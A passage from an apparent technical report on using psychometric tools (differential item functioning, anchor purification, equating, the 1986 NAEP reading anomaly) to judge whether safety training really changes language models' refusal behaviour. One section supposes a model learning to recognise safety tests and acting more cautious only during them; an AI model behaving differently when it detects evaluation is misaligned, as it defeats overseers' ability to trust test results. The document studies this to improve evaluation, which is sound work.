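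The lowest level of *measurement invariance*, *configural invariance*, requires only that the same items measure the same tendencies in both groups. Training would break it if refusals depended on one general tendency before and also on a separate habit of refusing long prompts afterward. *Metric invariance* adds equal discriminations, which rules out non-uniform DIF. *Scalar invariance* adds equal difficulties, which also rules out uniform DIF. (*Strict invariance* adds equal random error, but pass/fail items don't measure that separately.) To compare latent scores before and after training, an evaluator needs scalar invariance for the items used to link the two sets of scores. If the other items have changed, psychometricians call this *partial invariance*. Such checks are common for translated questionnaires, but *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports no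 known systematic use of them on translated benchmarks for language models.

A difference in pass rates alone is not DIF. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, a difference between groups that really do differ in what the test measures. In *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, men averaged 12.7 and women 11.9 on a 20-question test about homeostasis, yet no item showed significant DIF. In its simulated test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, two of the 20 items worked differently for men and women, yet the two groups' total scores had exactly the same distribution. So a safety score that stays the same after training is no evidence that the items have kept their meaning.

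### Comparing models with similar scores

To separate DIF from impact, the analyst compares test-takers with about the same latent score. The simplest way is the *Mantel–Haenszel procedure*, a 1959 method that uses the test score as a stand-in for θ. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test items.

Take 60 models that have not yet had a certain kind of safety training and 60 others that have. (Using different models keeps the groups independent.) The analyst sorts them into three bands by their score on the rest of the test. Real groups wouldn't divide so neatly, but say that each band contains 20 models from each group, with these results on the item in question:

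| Band | Before: passes / fails | After: passes / fails | Odds of a pass before | Odds of a pass after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 / 12 | 14 / 6 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.29 |
| Middle | 12 / 8 | 16 / 4 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0.38 |
| High | 16 / 4 | 18 / 2 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 0.44 |

If the item worked the same way in both groups, the odds ratios would be close to 1. The procedure combines them into one. Let A and B be the passes and fails before training in a band, C and D the passes and fails after it, and N the number of models in the band. The common odds ratio is

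α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = (48 + 48 + 32) / (168 + 128 + 72) = 0.35

(N is 40 in every band, so it cancels.) The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs many American exams, converts this ratio to a scale with zero in the middle:

Δ = −2.35 ln(α) = 2.48

A positive delta means that the item is easier for the second group, here the trained models, than for untrained models with similar latent scores.

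*The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* describes how the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) checks its national school tests. NCES sorts items into three categories by the size of their delta. Category A items have a delta that is below 1 or not significantly different from zero. Category C items have a delta that is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in category B. The item with a delta of 2.48 is a B because, with so few models, the standard error is about 1.0, which makes the delta significantly different from zero but not significantly greater than 1. With twice as many models and the same pass rates, it would be a C. NCES normally wants at least 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. Zwick (2012) reports in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that even with large samples, the C rule often misses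 items that do have DIF.

Analysts can also flag too many items. Testing 200 unchanged items at the 5% significance level will produce about ten false alarms. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study for the ACT, warns that when analysts flag only about 5% of items, many of the flags may be errors.

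Briggs and Claude Code's analysis of a 31-item mathematics test, taken by 755 girls and 745 boys, shows why the matching matters. Boys were 8 points ahead on item 8, but their advantage over girls of similar overall ability was small (Δ = −0.51, category A). On item 20 boys were 11 points ahead, and most of that gap remained after matching (Δ = −1.45, category B). Of the 31 items, 28 fell into category A and none into C.

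One weakness of the procedure that matters for safety benchmarks is that it is barely sensitive to changes in discrimination. Kaptur and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments*, took 29 items from a TIMSS mathematics test and calculated the delta that a change of 0.4 in difficulty or discrimination would produce. Changing the difficulty gave deltas from 0.42 to 2.55, while changing the discrimination never gave a delta above 0.06.

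The other weakness is that the total score is only a rough stand-in for θ. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, discusses when the Mantel–Haenszel and item response theory definitions of DIF agree. The standard case is the *Rasch model*, in which all items discriminate equally, but discrimination varies widely across items in the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted. When discriminations differ and trained models are safer on average, a trained model will tend to have a somewhat higher θ than an untrained model with the same total. Sharply discriminating items can then appear to favour the trained group. It is unclear how often this matters. The ACT study found that such items did tend to favour White examinees, but in its simulations differences in discrimination didn't cause more false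 flags than expected.

### Tests that allow for changed discrimination

*Logistic regression* uses the score S directly instead of cutting it into bands. With G = 0 before the training and G = 1 after it, the equation for one item is

log odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

The analyst fits the equation with S alone, then adds G, then adds the product SG. If adding G improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF, and if adding SG also improves it significantly, the DIF is non-uniform. For item 20 of the mathematics test, adding the group improved the fit by 18.5, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Adding the product improved it by 0.002, so the boys' advantage was about the same at every score. In the table of 120 models above, the gap in log odds shrinks from 1.25 in the low band to 0.81 in the high band. This might indicate non-uniform DIF, but 20 models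 per group in a band are far too few to tell.

Tests based on item response theory replace the total score with θ. The analyst puts the groups on one scale by giving the anchors the same parameters in both. The studied item is then fitted twice, first with shared parameters and then with separate ones. A *likelihood-ratio test* shows whether the separate parameters fit significantly better. A *Wald test* compares the two groups' estimates, allowing for their standard errors. These tests match the groups more accurately than the total score does but need more data. *Checking Equity* gives a guideline of 500 people per group for the three-parameter model, and with 246 men it had to leave out one of its 20 biology questions to get a good fit. *Residual-based methods*, which Wallin and Huang describe, fit a single set of parameters to everyone and look for items on which one group does better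 than the model predicts.

### Removing flagged anchors

All these tests match the groups on a score computed from the benchmark's own items. If training has changed how some of those items work, the groups are matched incorrectly, and stable items can look as if they have changed. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items that discriminate equally. On the true common scale, items 1 to 3 work the same in both groups, item 4 is 0.6 logits easier for the second group, and item 5 is 0.8 logits easier. If an analyst chooses item 5 as the anchor, it will show no change, items 1 to 3 will seem 0.8 logits harder for the second group, and that group's mean θ will come out 0.8 too high. This incorrect model fits the responses exactly as well as the true one.

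*Purification* is a stepwise search for good anchors. The analyst starts with all items as anchors, tests each one, removes those that seem to have changed, recalculates the matching score from the rest and tests every item again. The analyst stops when two rounds in a row flag the same items. Here is a simplified version with the five items, no random error and no true change in θ. At each step, the link is the anchors' average shift, and the analyst next removes the anchor that deviates most from it.

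| Anchors | Estimated gain in θ | Apparent shifts of items 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.28 | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.15 | −0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 0.45, 0.65 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.60, 0.80 |

The procedure reaches the right answer because most of the items are stable. Suppose instead that training has made items 3, 4 and 5 easier by 0.8 logits each and left items 1 and 2 unchanged. The first average is then 0.48, and items 1 and 2 deviate most. The analyst removes them one after the other, leaving three anchors that agree perfectly. The estimated gain in θ is now 0.8 although θ hasn't changed, so agreement among the anchors doesn't show that they are stable.

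Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF*, tested purification in 40 simulated conditions. It generally helped when all the DIF ran in one direction. When some items had become easier and others harder, so that the effects balanced, keeping all items generally worked better, but only slightly. They recommend purification when the pattern of DIF is unknown. Safety training will probably make most affected items easier, so purification seems right for it, as long as the affected items are a minority.

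After purification, the usual p-values are no longer reliable, because the analyst has used the same responses to choose the anchors and to test the items. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* also warns of *masking*, where several changed items keep one another from being detected, and *swamping*, where they make stable items look changed. The *lordif* software, which Briggs and Claude Code describe, keeps a flagged item instead of removing it, but gives it separate parameters in each group. The item still helps to measure θ within each group but no longer links the groups.

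### The last step of the running example

In the running example, the model passed 28 of the 40 anchors before the training and 30 after it, which gave an estimated training effect of 0.25 logits. Suppose that ten of the anchors closely resemble prompts in the training data, and that the evaluator identified these ten before looking at the results. The model went from 5 passes to 9 on these ten and from 23 to 21 on the other 30, so the overall gain came entirely from the anchors that resemble the training data.

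This is unlikely to be chance. Before the training the model failed 12 anchors, five of them among the ten. Four of the 12 later became passes, and all four came from those five. If resemblance to the training data made no difference, that would happen only about 1% of the time. The remaining 30 anchors give a negative effect:

ln(21/9) − ln(23/7) = 0.85 − 1.19 = −0.34

On this estimate, form Y is 0.88 logits easier than form X, and the original model would have refused about 85% of it. The training would then have lowered the refusal rate by 5 points instead of raising it by 4. But this negative result depends on two items that went from a pass to a fail, and if the training had no effect, two changed items would still move in the same direction half the time. The 95% interval for the change on the 30 anchors runs from about −16 to +2 points. So the evaluator has found no sign of a gain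 on kinds of prompt that the model didn't train on, but can't say that the training did harm.

Whether to drop the ten items depends on why they became easier. Perhaps they all use a well-known jailbreak, such as a role-play in which the model must answer as a character without rules. If the training taught the model to recognise that jailbreak, but it still gives the same harmful information when asked in another way, then the items have become easier without a rise in θ, and dropping them removes an artefact. But some of form Y's other 160 items may use the same jailbreak. The training would have made those items easier too, so part of the 0.88 logits would be due to the training rather than to form Y, and 85% would be too high a guess for the original model.

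On the other hand, the ten may all be about a particular danger, such as biological weapons, that the original model handled badly. If the trained model also refuses new, quite differently worded requests about biological weapons, it has improved at something the benchmark is meant to measure, so dropping the ten would remove part of the real effect. *Checking Equity* describes a similar case from a Czech medical school entrance exam. Women did better than men of similar ability on a question about childhood illnesses, probably because they had spent more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, points out that removing some anchors may leave a set that no longer represents the content of the test.

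Testing programmes leave this decision to people because it can't be made statistically. According to NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*, a committee of test developers and subject specialists reviews the flagged items and judges whether the difference is unfair. An evaluator of language models has an advantage over such a committee because they can ask the model more questions. They can write new prompts that ask for the same harmful things in other words, and harmless prompts that use the wording of the ten. The model has probably learned to recognise the danger if it refuses the new harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, and has learned the wording if it does the opposite.

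When the gain is real but narrow, reweighting the anchors makes more sense than keeping or dropping all ten. The pass rate rose by 40 points on the ten and fell by 6.7 on the others. If prompts like the ten make up a share w of what the evaluator cares about, the overall change is

40w − 6.7(1 − w)

When w is 25%, their share of the anchors, the effect is the 5-point gain from before. It is zero when w is about 14% and a 4-point loss when w is 5%. The evaluator should choose w before seeing the results, since the sign of the effect depends on it.

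### Changes that no item test can detect

DIF tests compare items with each other, so they cannot distinguish a shift that is the same on every item from a rise in θ.

Such a change is quite possible, since a model might learn to recognise safety tests and become more cautious during them. All the prompts on the benchmark would become easier together, no item would stand out, and purification would remove nothing. θ would really have risen if it means the tendency to refuse harmful requests on tests, but perhaps not if it means the tendency to refuse them from ordinary users. Briggs and Claude Code make the same point about people, noting that when all the items on a test are biased against a group, its scores can't separate the bias from a real difference in ability. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the model's answers to harmful requests in real use or to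 prompts that don't look like a test.

### Methods that need no known anchors

Some methods put both groups on one scale without anyone choosing anchors in advance. They do so by assuming something about the overall pattern of changes. If δⱼ is the apparent shift of item j and all items discriminate equally, the *minimal L1* method from *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* chooses the constant c that makes

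Σ |δⱼ − c|

as small as possible. The answer is the median shift. (When discriminations differ, it is a weighted median of each item's shift divided by its discrimination.) In Wallin and Huang's five-item example the median is 0, which is correct. Another common rule makes the shifts average to zero, and this would credit the second group with a gain in θ of 0.28. The data are the same in both cases, and only the assumption differs.

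If the items have equal discriminations and more than half of them are stable, the median is sure to be right. Unlike purification, the minimal L1 method also gives valid confidence intervals and p-values, provided its assumption holds and the groups are large. A related approach, *regularisation*, fits all the shifts at once and penalises each nonzero shift, so most shrink to zero. It also relies on most items being stable, and the shrinkage biases its estimates.

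In education, it is usually fair to assume that most items keep their meaning. Test writers try to make every question work the same way for everyone, and analysts expect to find only a few that don't. Safety training isn't designed to keep most of a benchmark's items working the same way. If the training prompts cover the same hazards and attack methods as the benchmark, most of the items may have changed, and methods that assume most items are unchanged will then count the change as a gain in θ.

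An assumption that no item is perfectly stable may be more realistic. *Approximate invariance* lets every item shift a little, with shifts that follow a normal distribution around zero:

δⱼ ~ N(0, ω²)

The result can depend on the small ω the analyst chooses, so Wallin and Huang advise trying several values. The method also assumes the shifts are centred at zero, so it doesn't help when the training has moved most items in the same direction.

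*Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many groups at once, such as the countries in PISA. No item has to be stable in every country, as long as most combinations of item and country are unaffected. This could suit a developer with many trained versions of a model, where a few items behave unusually in each version and those items differ between versions. The method avoids the cut-offs that PISA uses to decide when a country's results on an item deviate too much. PISA gradually lowered its cut-off from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022, without clearly explaining why.

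A more limited method compares pairs of items without drawing conclusions about θ. Bechger and Maris (2014) test whether the difference in difficulty between two items is the same in both groups. A shift in θ changes the apparent difficulty of both items equally and cancels out, so this difference is identified without anchors. In the running example, if θ stayed the same, the ten anchors that resemble the training data became 2.20 logits easier and the other 30 became 0.34 logits harder. Relative to the 30, the ten became about 2.5 logits easier. That estimate is the same whichever set is stable, so it can't show which set moved.

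### One model before and one after

Almost all the methods so far need groups of test-takers. An evaluator comparing one model before training with one after has only one model in each group, and each item gives only a pass or a fail for each model. Matching doesn't work, because a band contains at most one model from each group and often none. The evaluator can use *McNemar's test* to compare the number of items that went from pass to fail with the number that went from fail to pass. But this tests whether the model's score has changed, not whether any particular item has changed its meaning. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to compare language models' answers in Chinese and English over repeated runs, and says that the differences it finds are not DIF in the usual sense.

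One remedy is to sample many answers to each prompt. Suppose that the model refuses a prompt in 20 of 50 tries before the training and in 40 of 50 after it. The item has become 1.8 logits easier for this model, with a standard error of about 0.5. If the median shift across all items is 0.25 logits, this item has shifted much more than is typical. With enough tries, the evaluator can estimate a shift for each item and apply the median rule or compare pairs. This fails for prompts that the model always or never refuses, because the shift in logits has no finite estimate. Also, since all the answers come from one model, they show how the item changed for that model but not whether the training would change it in the same way for another.

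The evaluator needs several training runs to learn that. Repeating the training on the same original model with different random seeds shows which shifts recur. Repeating it on different original models is more informative because their latent scores vary, so the evaluator can match trained and untrained models and look for non-uniform DIF. It is also expensive. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, 60 models in each group were still too few to put a large shift into category C.

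The cheapest option is to use items whose parameters are already known from many earlier models. The evaluator estimates the trained model's θ from anchors that they trust, calculates its chance p of passing each suspect item, and compares the expected number of passes with the actual one:

z = (actual passes − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

If earlier models with the same θ passed each of the ten suspicious anchors half the time, the expected number of passes is 5 and z is (9 − 5)/√2.5 ≈ 2.5. A value that large would be rare if the items had kept their meaning. But the formula assumes independent responses, so z overstates the evidence if the ten items are versions of one script. The item parameters also have to come from models that hadn't trained on similar prompts, because otherwise the items may already have changed meaning when their difficulty was estimated.

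## Human testing: what simulations, changed exams and trials have shown

Linking methods and DIF tests depend on assumptions that researchers can't check from a single before-and-after comparison. Education researchers can check some of them using exams that thousands of people took and randomised trials in which every answer was recorded.

### A trial of 69 equating methods

Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, tried 69 methods on 1,000 real exams from two Cambridge exam boards. Each exam had at least 5,000 candidates, who had all answered the same questions. The researchers randomly split each exam's questions into two forms with some shared anchors, and used all the candidates' answers to work out the true conversion between the forms. They then used each method to estimate that conversion from only one group's answers to form X and another group's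 answers to form Y.

The researchers varied three conditions, which gave 60 scenarios. Each form had 50 to 2,000 candidates, and anchor questions made up 18% to 40% of the form. The two groups either had equal average ability or differed by about 0.4 or 0.8 standard deviations. To create the largest gap, they split the candidates by whether they had passed a particular question, which about half had, and then discarded that question.

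The table gives the average error of the best method in each scenario where the forms shared a quarter of their content. The errors are percentages of the maximum mark.

| Candidates per form | Equal groups | Gap of 0.4 SD | Gap of 0.8 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.40 |

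Going from 50 to 2,000 candidates removed almost four-fifths of the error when the groups were equal, but only half when they were most unequal. An error of two or three points would be tolerable next to the ten-point gain in the running example, but it includes only the error from converting between forms. Chance error in the model's two scores adds to it.

One poor choice of method, *frequency estimation*, did much worse when the groups were unequal. It is a form of equipercentile equating that uses anchor scores to estimate how each group would have done on the form it didn't take. Without smoothing, its median error for the shortest anchors and the largest gap between the groups was 8.1% with 50 candidates and 6.5% with 2,000. Lengthening the anchors to 40% of the form reduced the error only to 6.8% for the smallest samples, but roughly halved it, to 3.3%, with 2,000 candidates. Anchor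 length hardly mattered when the groups were equal.

The error that remains with 2,000 candidates is mostly bias. Benton and Carroll found that many traditional methods adjust too little for a gap in ability, especially those that ignore measurement error in the anchor. In their study, the more able group took form Y, and these methods made form Y look easier than it was. If safety training worked and the safer model took form Y, an analyst using these methods would likewise attribute part of the improvement to easier items and underestimate the effect of the training. Methods based on item response theory had much less of this bias.

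The best method depended largely on sample size. With 500 or more candidates and unequal groups, the best methods were item response models that let discrimination vary between items, and one of these performed best in 18 of the 60 scenarios. With 100 or fewer candidates, simpler methods usually performed best, including a Rasch-type model and *odds-transform equating*, which Benton and Carroll developed for the study. Odds-transform equating uses a curve that converts zero to zero, full marks to full marks and the mean of one form to the mean of the other. A constant shift in logits, like the one in the running example, also makes these three conversions, so it is a reasonable choice when data are scarce. The more elaborate models sometimes produced very large errors with 50 or 100 candidates, probably because the software failed to converge.

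The differences among sensible methods were small. The top three in a scenario were often within 0.1 percentage points of each other, whereas the gap between the groups could add a whole point. An evaluator therefore gains more from finding panel models that resemble the original model than from looking for a better formula.

A panel of 50 language models also contains less information than 50 exam candidates, because many models descend from the same base model. If n models come in families of m, and the scores within a family correlate at r, the panel is worth about

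n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. Fifty models in five families of ten, with r = 0.8, are worth about six. That is far below the smallest sample in the Cambridge study.

### When to leave the scores alone

One of the 69 methods was to do nothing and treat equal percentages on the two forms as equivalent. It was never the best on average, and 38 of the other 68 methods beat it in all 60 scenarios. The error from doing nothing is the true difference between the forms, so it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With 50 candidates it was comparable to the errors of many other methods, but with 2,000 it was far larger.

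Benton and Carroll acknowledge that doing nothing might work better if there is outside evidence that the forms are equally hard, such as a small pretest. For a safety benchmark, randomly assigning items to large forms would provide such evidence. The random split in their study was weak evidence because the forms averaged only about 17 to 20 questions, so chance could still make them quite unequal in difficulty.

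A compromise is to make only part of the adjustment. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a bibliography from an American society of testing specialists, describes a study of a *synthetic function*, which is a weighted average of a traditional equating and no equating at all. Suppose a link makes form Y look 6 points easier, with a standard error of 6 points, and past versions of the benchmark have typically differed by 4 points in one direction or the other. If the analyst weights the two pieces of evidence by their precision, the link gets a weight of

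4² / (4² + 6²) = 0.31

and the adjustment shrinks from 6 points to about 1.8.

The Cambridge study's design rules out the danger that anchor questions change between forms. Each candidate answered each anchor question once, at one place in one exam, and the researchers only later decided which form the answer belonged to. In a real testing programme, the anchors appear in different booklets, often years apart. The best-known case where this caused trouble comes from the United States.

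### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what they know. Its reading scores fell steeply from 1984 to 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but seemed to rise slightly among 13-year-olds. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in NAEP's 18 years. Officials thought such a large fall in two years was implausible and delayed releasing the results for months.

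NAEP had reused questions from 1984, so the two tests shared anchor questions, but these now appeared in a different order and alongside different questions. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, also reports that pupils took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their background.

In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) investigated the anomaly for the Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the changes to the test, and concluded that the existing data couldn't show how large an effect those changes had. An evaluator who has only X(before) and Y(after) likewise can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change of test.

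The Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, and most of them blamed the changes in the test. They also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high, because school reforms may have led weaker 17-year-olds to drop out. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and reflected a move away from teaching phonics. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain it. He also noted that the gap between strong and weak pupils was much wider in 1986 than in 1984. If the new test was harder mainly for weak pupils, as the panel thought possible, applying the same correction to everyone would not have fixed the scores.

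Getting the missing evidence required a new experiment, so NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the reported declines probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. Since 13-year-olds had originally seemed to improve, the 1986 test had apparently raised their scores and lowered those of the other two groups. The researchers admitted that they didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP still declined to report the 1986 scores.

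Later accounts differ on how much of the fall was caused by changes to the test. Zwick (1992) attributes it partly to those changes. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, attributes it to several changes in procedure rather than to any change in reading ability. The slight decline that remained after the experiment fits Zwick's account better.

The 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." In practice, it recommended using new items for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Benchmark maintainers could likewise include each new prompt in two consecutive versions of the benchmark before counting it in any comparison over time.

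*Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, explains what the anomaly means for item response theory. In these models, the chance of passing an item depends only on θ and the item's own parameters, not on neighbouring items, its position or the time allowed. This assumption is never quite true, but the error is often too small to matter. However, the error can obscure the change being measured when that change is also small.

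If a language model receives each prompt in an empty context, the item has no neighbours, so the simplest context effects don't arise. But they can return when several items share one conversation or when an item is a step in a long agent task. A request for malware may get a different answer after nine ordinary coding tasks than on its own. Changing the system prompt, the available tools or the limit on answer length also changes the context, even if the item's wording stays the same. An evaluator can measure the effect of these changes by running the same model on the same prompts under the old and new conditions, as NAEP did with its pupils in 1988.

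### When keeping the test the same is not enough

After the 1986 results, NAEP separated its long-term trend assessment from its main one. The main assessment could follow changes in teaching, while the trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. Kolen warns that even an unchanged test may not keep measuring the same thing. He cites Zwick's example of an acid rain question that appeared in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science. The same could happen to a benchmark prompt built on a jailbreak that becomes famous. Later models would be trained on discussions of it and might learn to refuse that one trick.

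A frozen test can also become irrelevant. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, notes that the first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a fundamental tension between updating the content to keep it useful and keeping it the same to measure change. When NAEP updated the trend assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP reported both on the existing scale.

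Giving both versions of a test and equating them may still leave errors for particular groups. In 2017 NAEP moved its main assessment from paper to computers, gave some pupils the paper version, and equated the two. Johns Hopkins Institute for Education Policy's *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018) reports that 21 differences between the paper averages and the equated online averages, in 19 states, were still statistically significant. NAEP tested two subjects in two grades in every state, or about 200 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about ten significant differences. Fewer than half of the 21 would have turned a state's gain into a loss or the reverse. But a link that was right for the country may have been wrong for some states, and an evaluator runs the same risk when applying the average link from a panel of models to a single model.

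Two tests of the same subject can also show different gaps between groups, which suggests that the choice of items matters. In the 1996 NAEP science assessments, the median boy near the end of school scored higher than the median girl on both the trend and main tests. His lead, as a fraction of half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile scores, was 0.35 on the trend assessment and 0.22 on the main one. Kolen suggests that the trend assessment's heavier use of multiple-choice questions may be part of the reason, although one test sampled pupils by age and the other by grade.

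### One treatment, many item effects

In a randomised trial, the treated and untreated groups take the same test at the same time, so a difference between forms can't masquerade as an effect. The treatment may still affect some items much more than others, and then the result depends on which items the researchers happened to use. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix (2023), in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model*, proposed to give every item its own effect. In the simplest version, the log odds that person i passes item j are

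θᵢ − bⱼ + (β + ζⱼ)Tᵢ

Here T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others, β is the average effect, and ζⱼ (zeta) is how much the effect on item j differs from that average. The model also estimates σ, the standard deviation of the ζⱼ values.

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, applied models of this kind to millions of item responses from trials in education, economics and health. They found variation between items that the average effects had hidden, and they warn that ignoring it can make standard errors too small. To see why, take a trial with an average effect of 0.25 logits, a standard error of 0.08 from the sample of people, a 20-item test and σ = 0.4. If the 20 items are themselves a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the average effect is

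√(0.08² + 0.4²/20) = 0.12

The 95% interval widens from 0.09–0.41 to 0.01–0.49. A second test with 20 new items would also differ from the average, so the interval for the treatment's effect on that test runs from −0.04 to 0.54. A result that looked secure on the original test might therefore disappear on the new one. Testing more people would reduce the standard error of 0.08, but only adding items would reduce the rest of the uncertainty.

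Evaluators of language models are less likely to make this mistake. In a trial with thousands of pupils, researchers can easily treat the pupils as the sample and the items as fixed. With one model before the intervention and one after, the items are the only sample, and Miller's standard errors are calculated on that basis. They therefore include the variation in effects between items, provided the items are a fair sample of the prompts that matter.

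Uneven item effects can also make an intervention falsely appear to help some people more than others. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues analysed a trial of a reading programme for second-grade pupils in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*. The programme's effect appeared to depend on pupils' pretest scores, but this came from a correlation between how easy an item was and how much the programme affected it. They show that researchers can't tell the two explanations apart using total scores.

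This can happen under the logistic model. In a test where half the items have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1, a treatment might make every easy item one logit easier for everyone and leave the hard items unchanged. A weak pupil with θ = −1 then goes from 50% to 73% on the easy items, while a strong pupil with θ = 1 goes from 88% to 95%. Over the whole test, the weak pupil gains about 12 points and the strong pupil about 4. The treatment seems to help weak pupils three times as much, although it changed each item equally for both. A developer who finds that safety training helps unsafe models most should check for the same pattern before concluding that safe models don't need it.

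### Teaching to the items

A treatment can affect some items more than others because of what it does. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) applies the approach to antidepressants, where the items are symptoms on a rating scale. A drug that mainly helped people sleep would improve the sleep items and so reduce the total score, even if it did not improve their mood. In schools, a similar worry is that teachers coach pupils for the questions they expect. The Psychometric Society's training session *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* connects item-level effects with this kind of score inflation and with whether learning transfers to other tasks.

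The model can test for it directly if someone has labelled the items in advance. Let R be 1 for items that resemble the training material and 0 for the rest, and replace the average effect β with

β₀ + β₁Rⱼ

Now β₀ is the effect on unfamiliar items, and β₁ is the extra effect on familiar ones. In the running example, β₀ is −0.34, estimated from the 30 anchors that don't resemble the training data, and β₁ is 2.54, the extra shift of the ten that do. The evaluator can report both numbers without deciding whether the ten items belong in the test. Both estimates are very uncertain with so few items.

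### A robust estimate for comparison

Often nobody knows which items a treatment has favoured. An analyst can then calculate the effect twice, once as an ordinary average over the items and once with a *robust* estimator, which gives little or no weight to outliers. Suppose a trial finds these effects, in logits, on ten items: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 1.20 and 1.40. The ordinary average is 0.42, which is larger than eight of the ten effects.

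One standard robust method, the *bisquare*, starts from the median and gives each item a weight that depends on its distance d from the current estimate:

weight = (1 − (d/c)²)² if d is less than c, and 0 otherwise

The analyst takes the weighted average, measures the distances again from that average, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The constant c is usually a little under five standard errors of an item's effect, so if each effect has a standard error of 0.15, c is about 0.7. The estimate settles at 0.20, less than half of the ordinary effect. The first eight items have weights between 0.91 and 1, and the last two have weights of zero.

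The outliers here are so far from the rest that nobody needs a significance test. In closer cases, the analyst can test the gap between the two estimates. Suppose that the ordinary estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and the robust one is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.12. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.10 to 0.50 and −0.09 to 0.39, overlap a good deal, but both estimates use the same responses, so most of their error is shared. If no item is unusual, the ordinary estimate is the more precise one, and the robust estimate is roughly the same number with some noise added. In large samples the standard error of the gap is then

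√(0.12² − 0.10²) = 0.066

The gap of 0.15 is 2.3 times that, which chance would produce only about 2% of the time.

A significant gap means the reported effect depends heavily on a few items. The number to report depends on the question. If the two outlying items cover a danger the training was meant to fix, 0.42 is a fair summary of performance on this test. For a new form without such items, 0.20 is a better guess. Like the median shift, the robust estimate is inaccurate if the training moved most of the items together.

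To use this method on a language model, a developer needs an effect and a standard error for each item. Trials estimate these from large numbers of people. A developer can estimate them by sampling many answers per prompt, but the results then apply only to that one model. More elaborate statistical models can also give biased estimates when the effect varies between test-takers. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tested a statistical model that estimates a treatment's effect on θ and assumes the effect is the same for everyone. When that was true, the model recovered the correct effect of 2. When the effect still averaged 2 but varied between people with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates were substantially biased. An analyst could add that variation to the model, but could not estimate its size well from a few training runs on related base models.

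## Response data from many models: do safety items measure the same thing?

Linking two safety tests assumes that both measure the same tendency and that the anchor items measure it the same way in every model. Researchers can check these assumptions for existing models by giving many of them the same prompts and recording which items each one passes. If both assumptions hold, a model's latent score and the items' parameters should be enough to predict its responses, whichever company built it.

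### Eight benchmarks and about three tendencies

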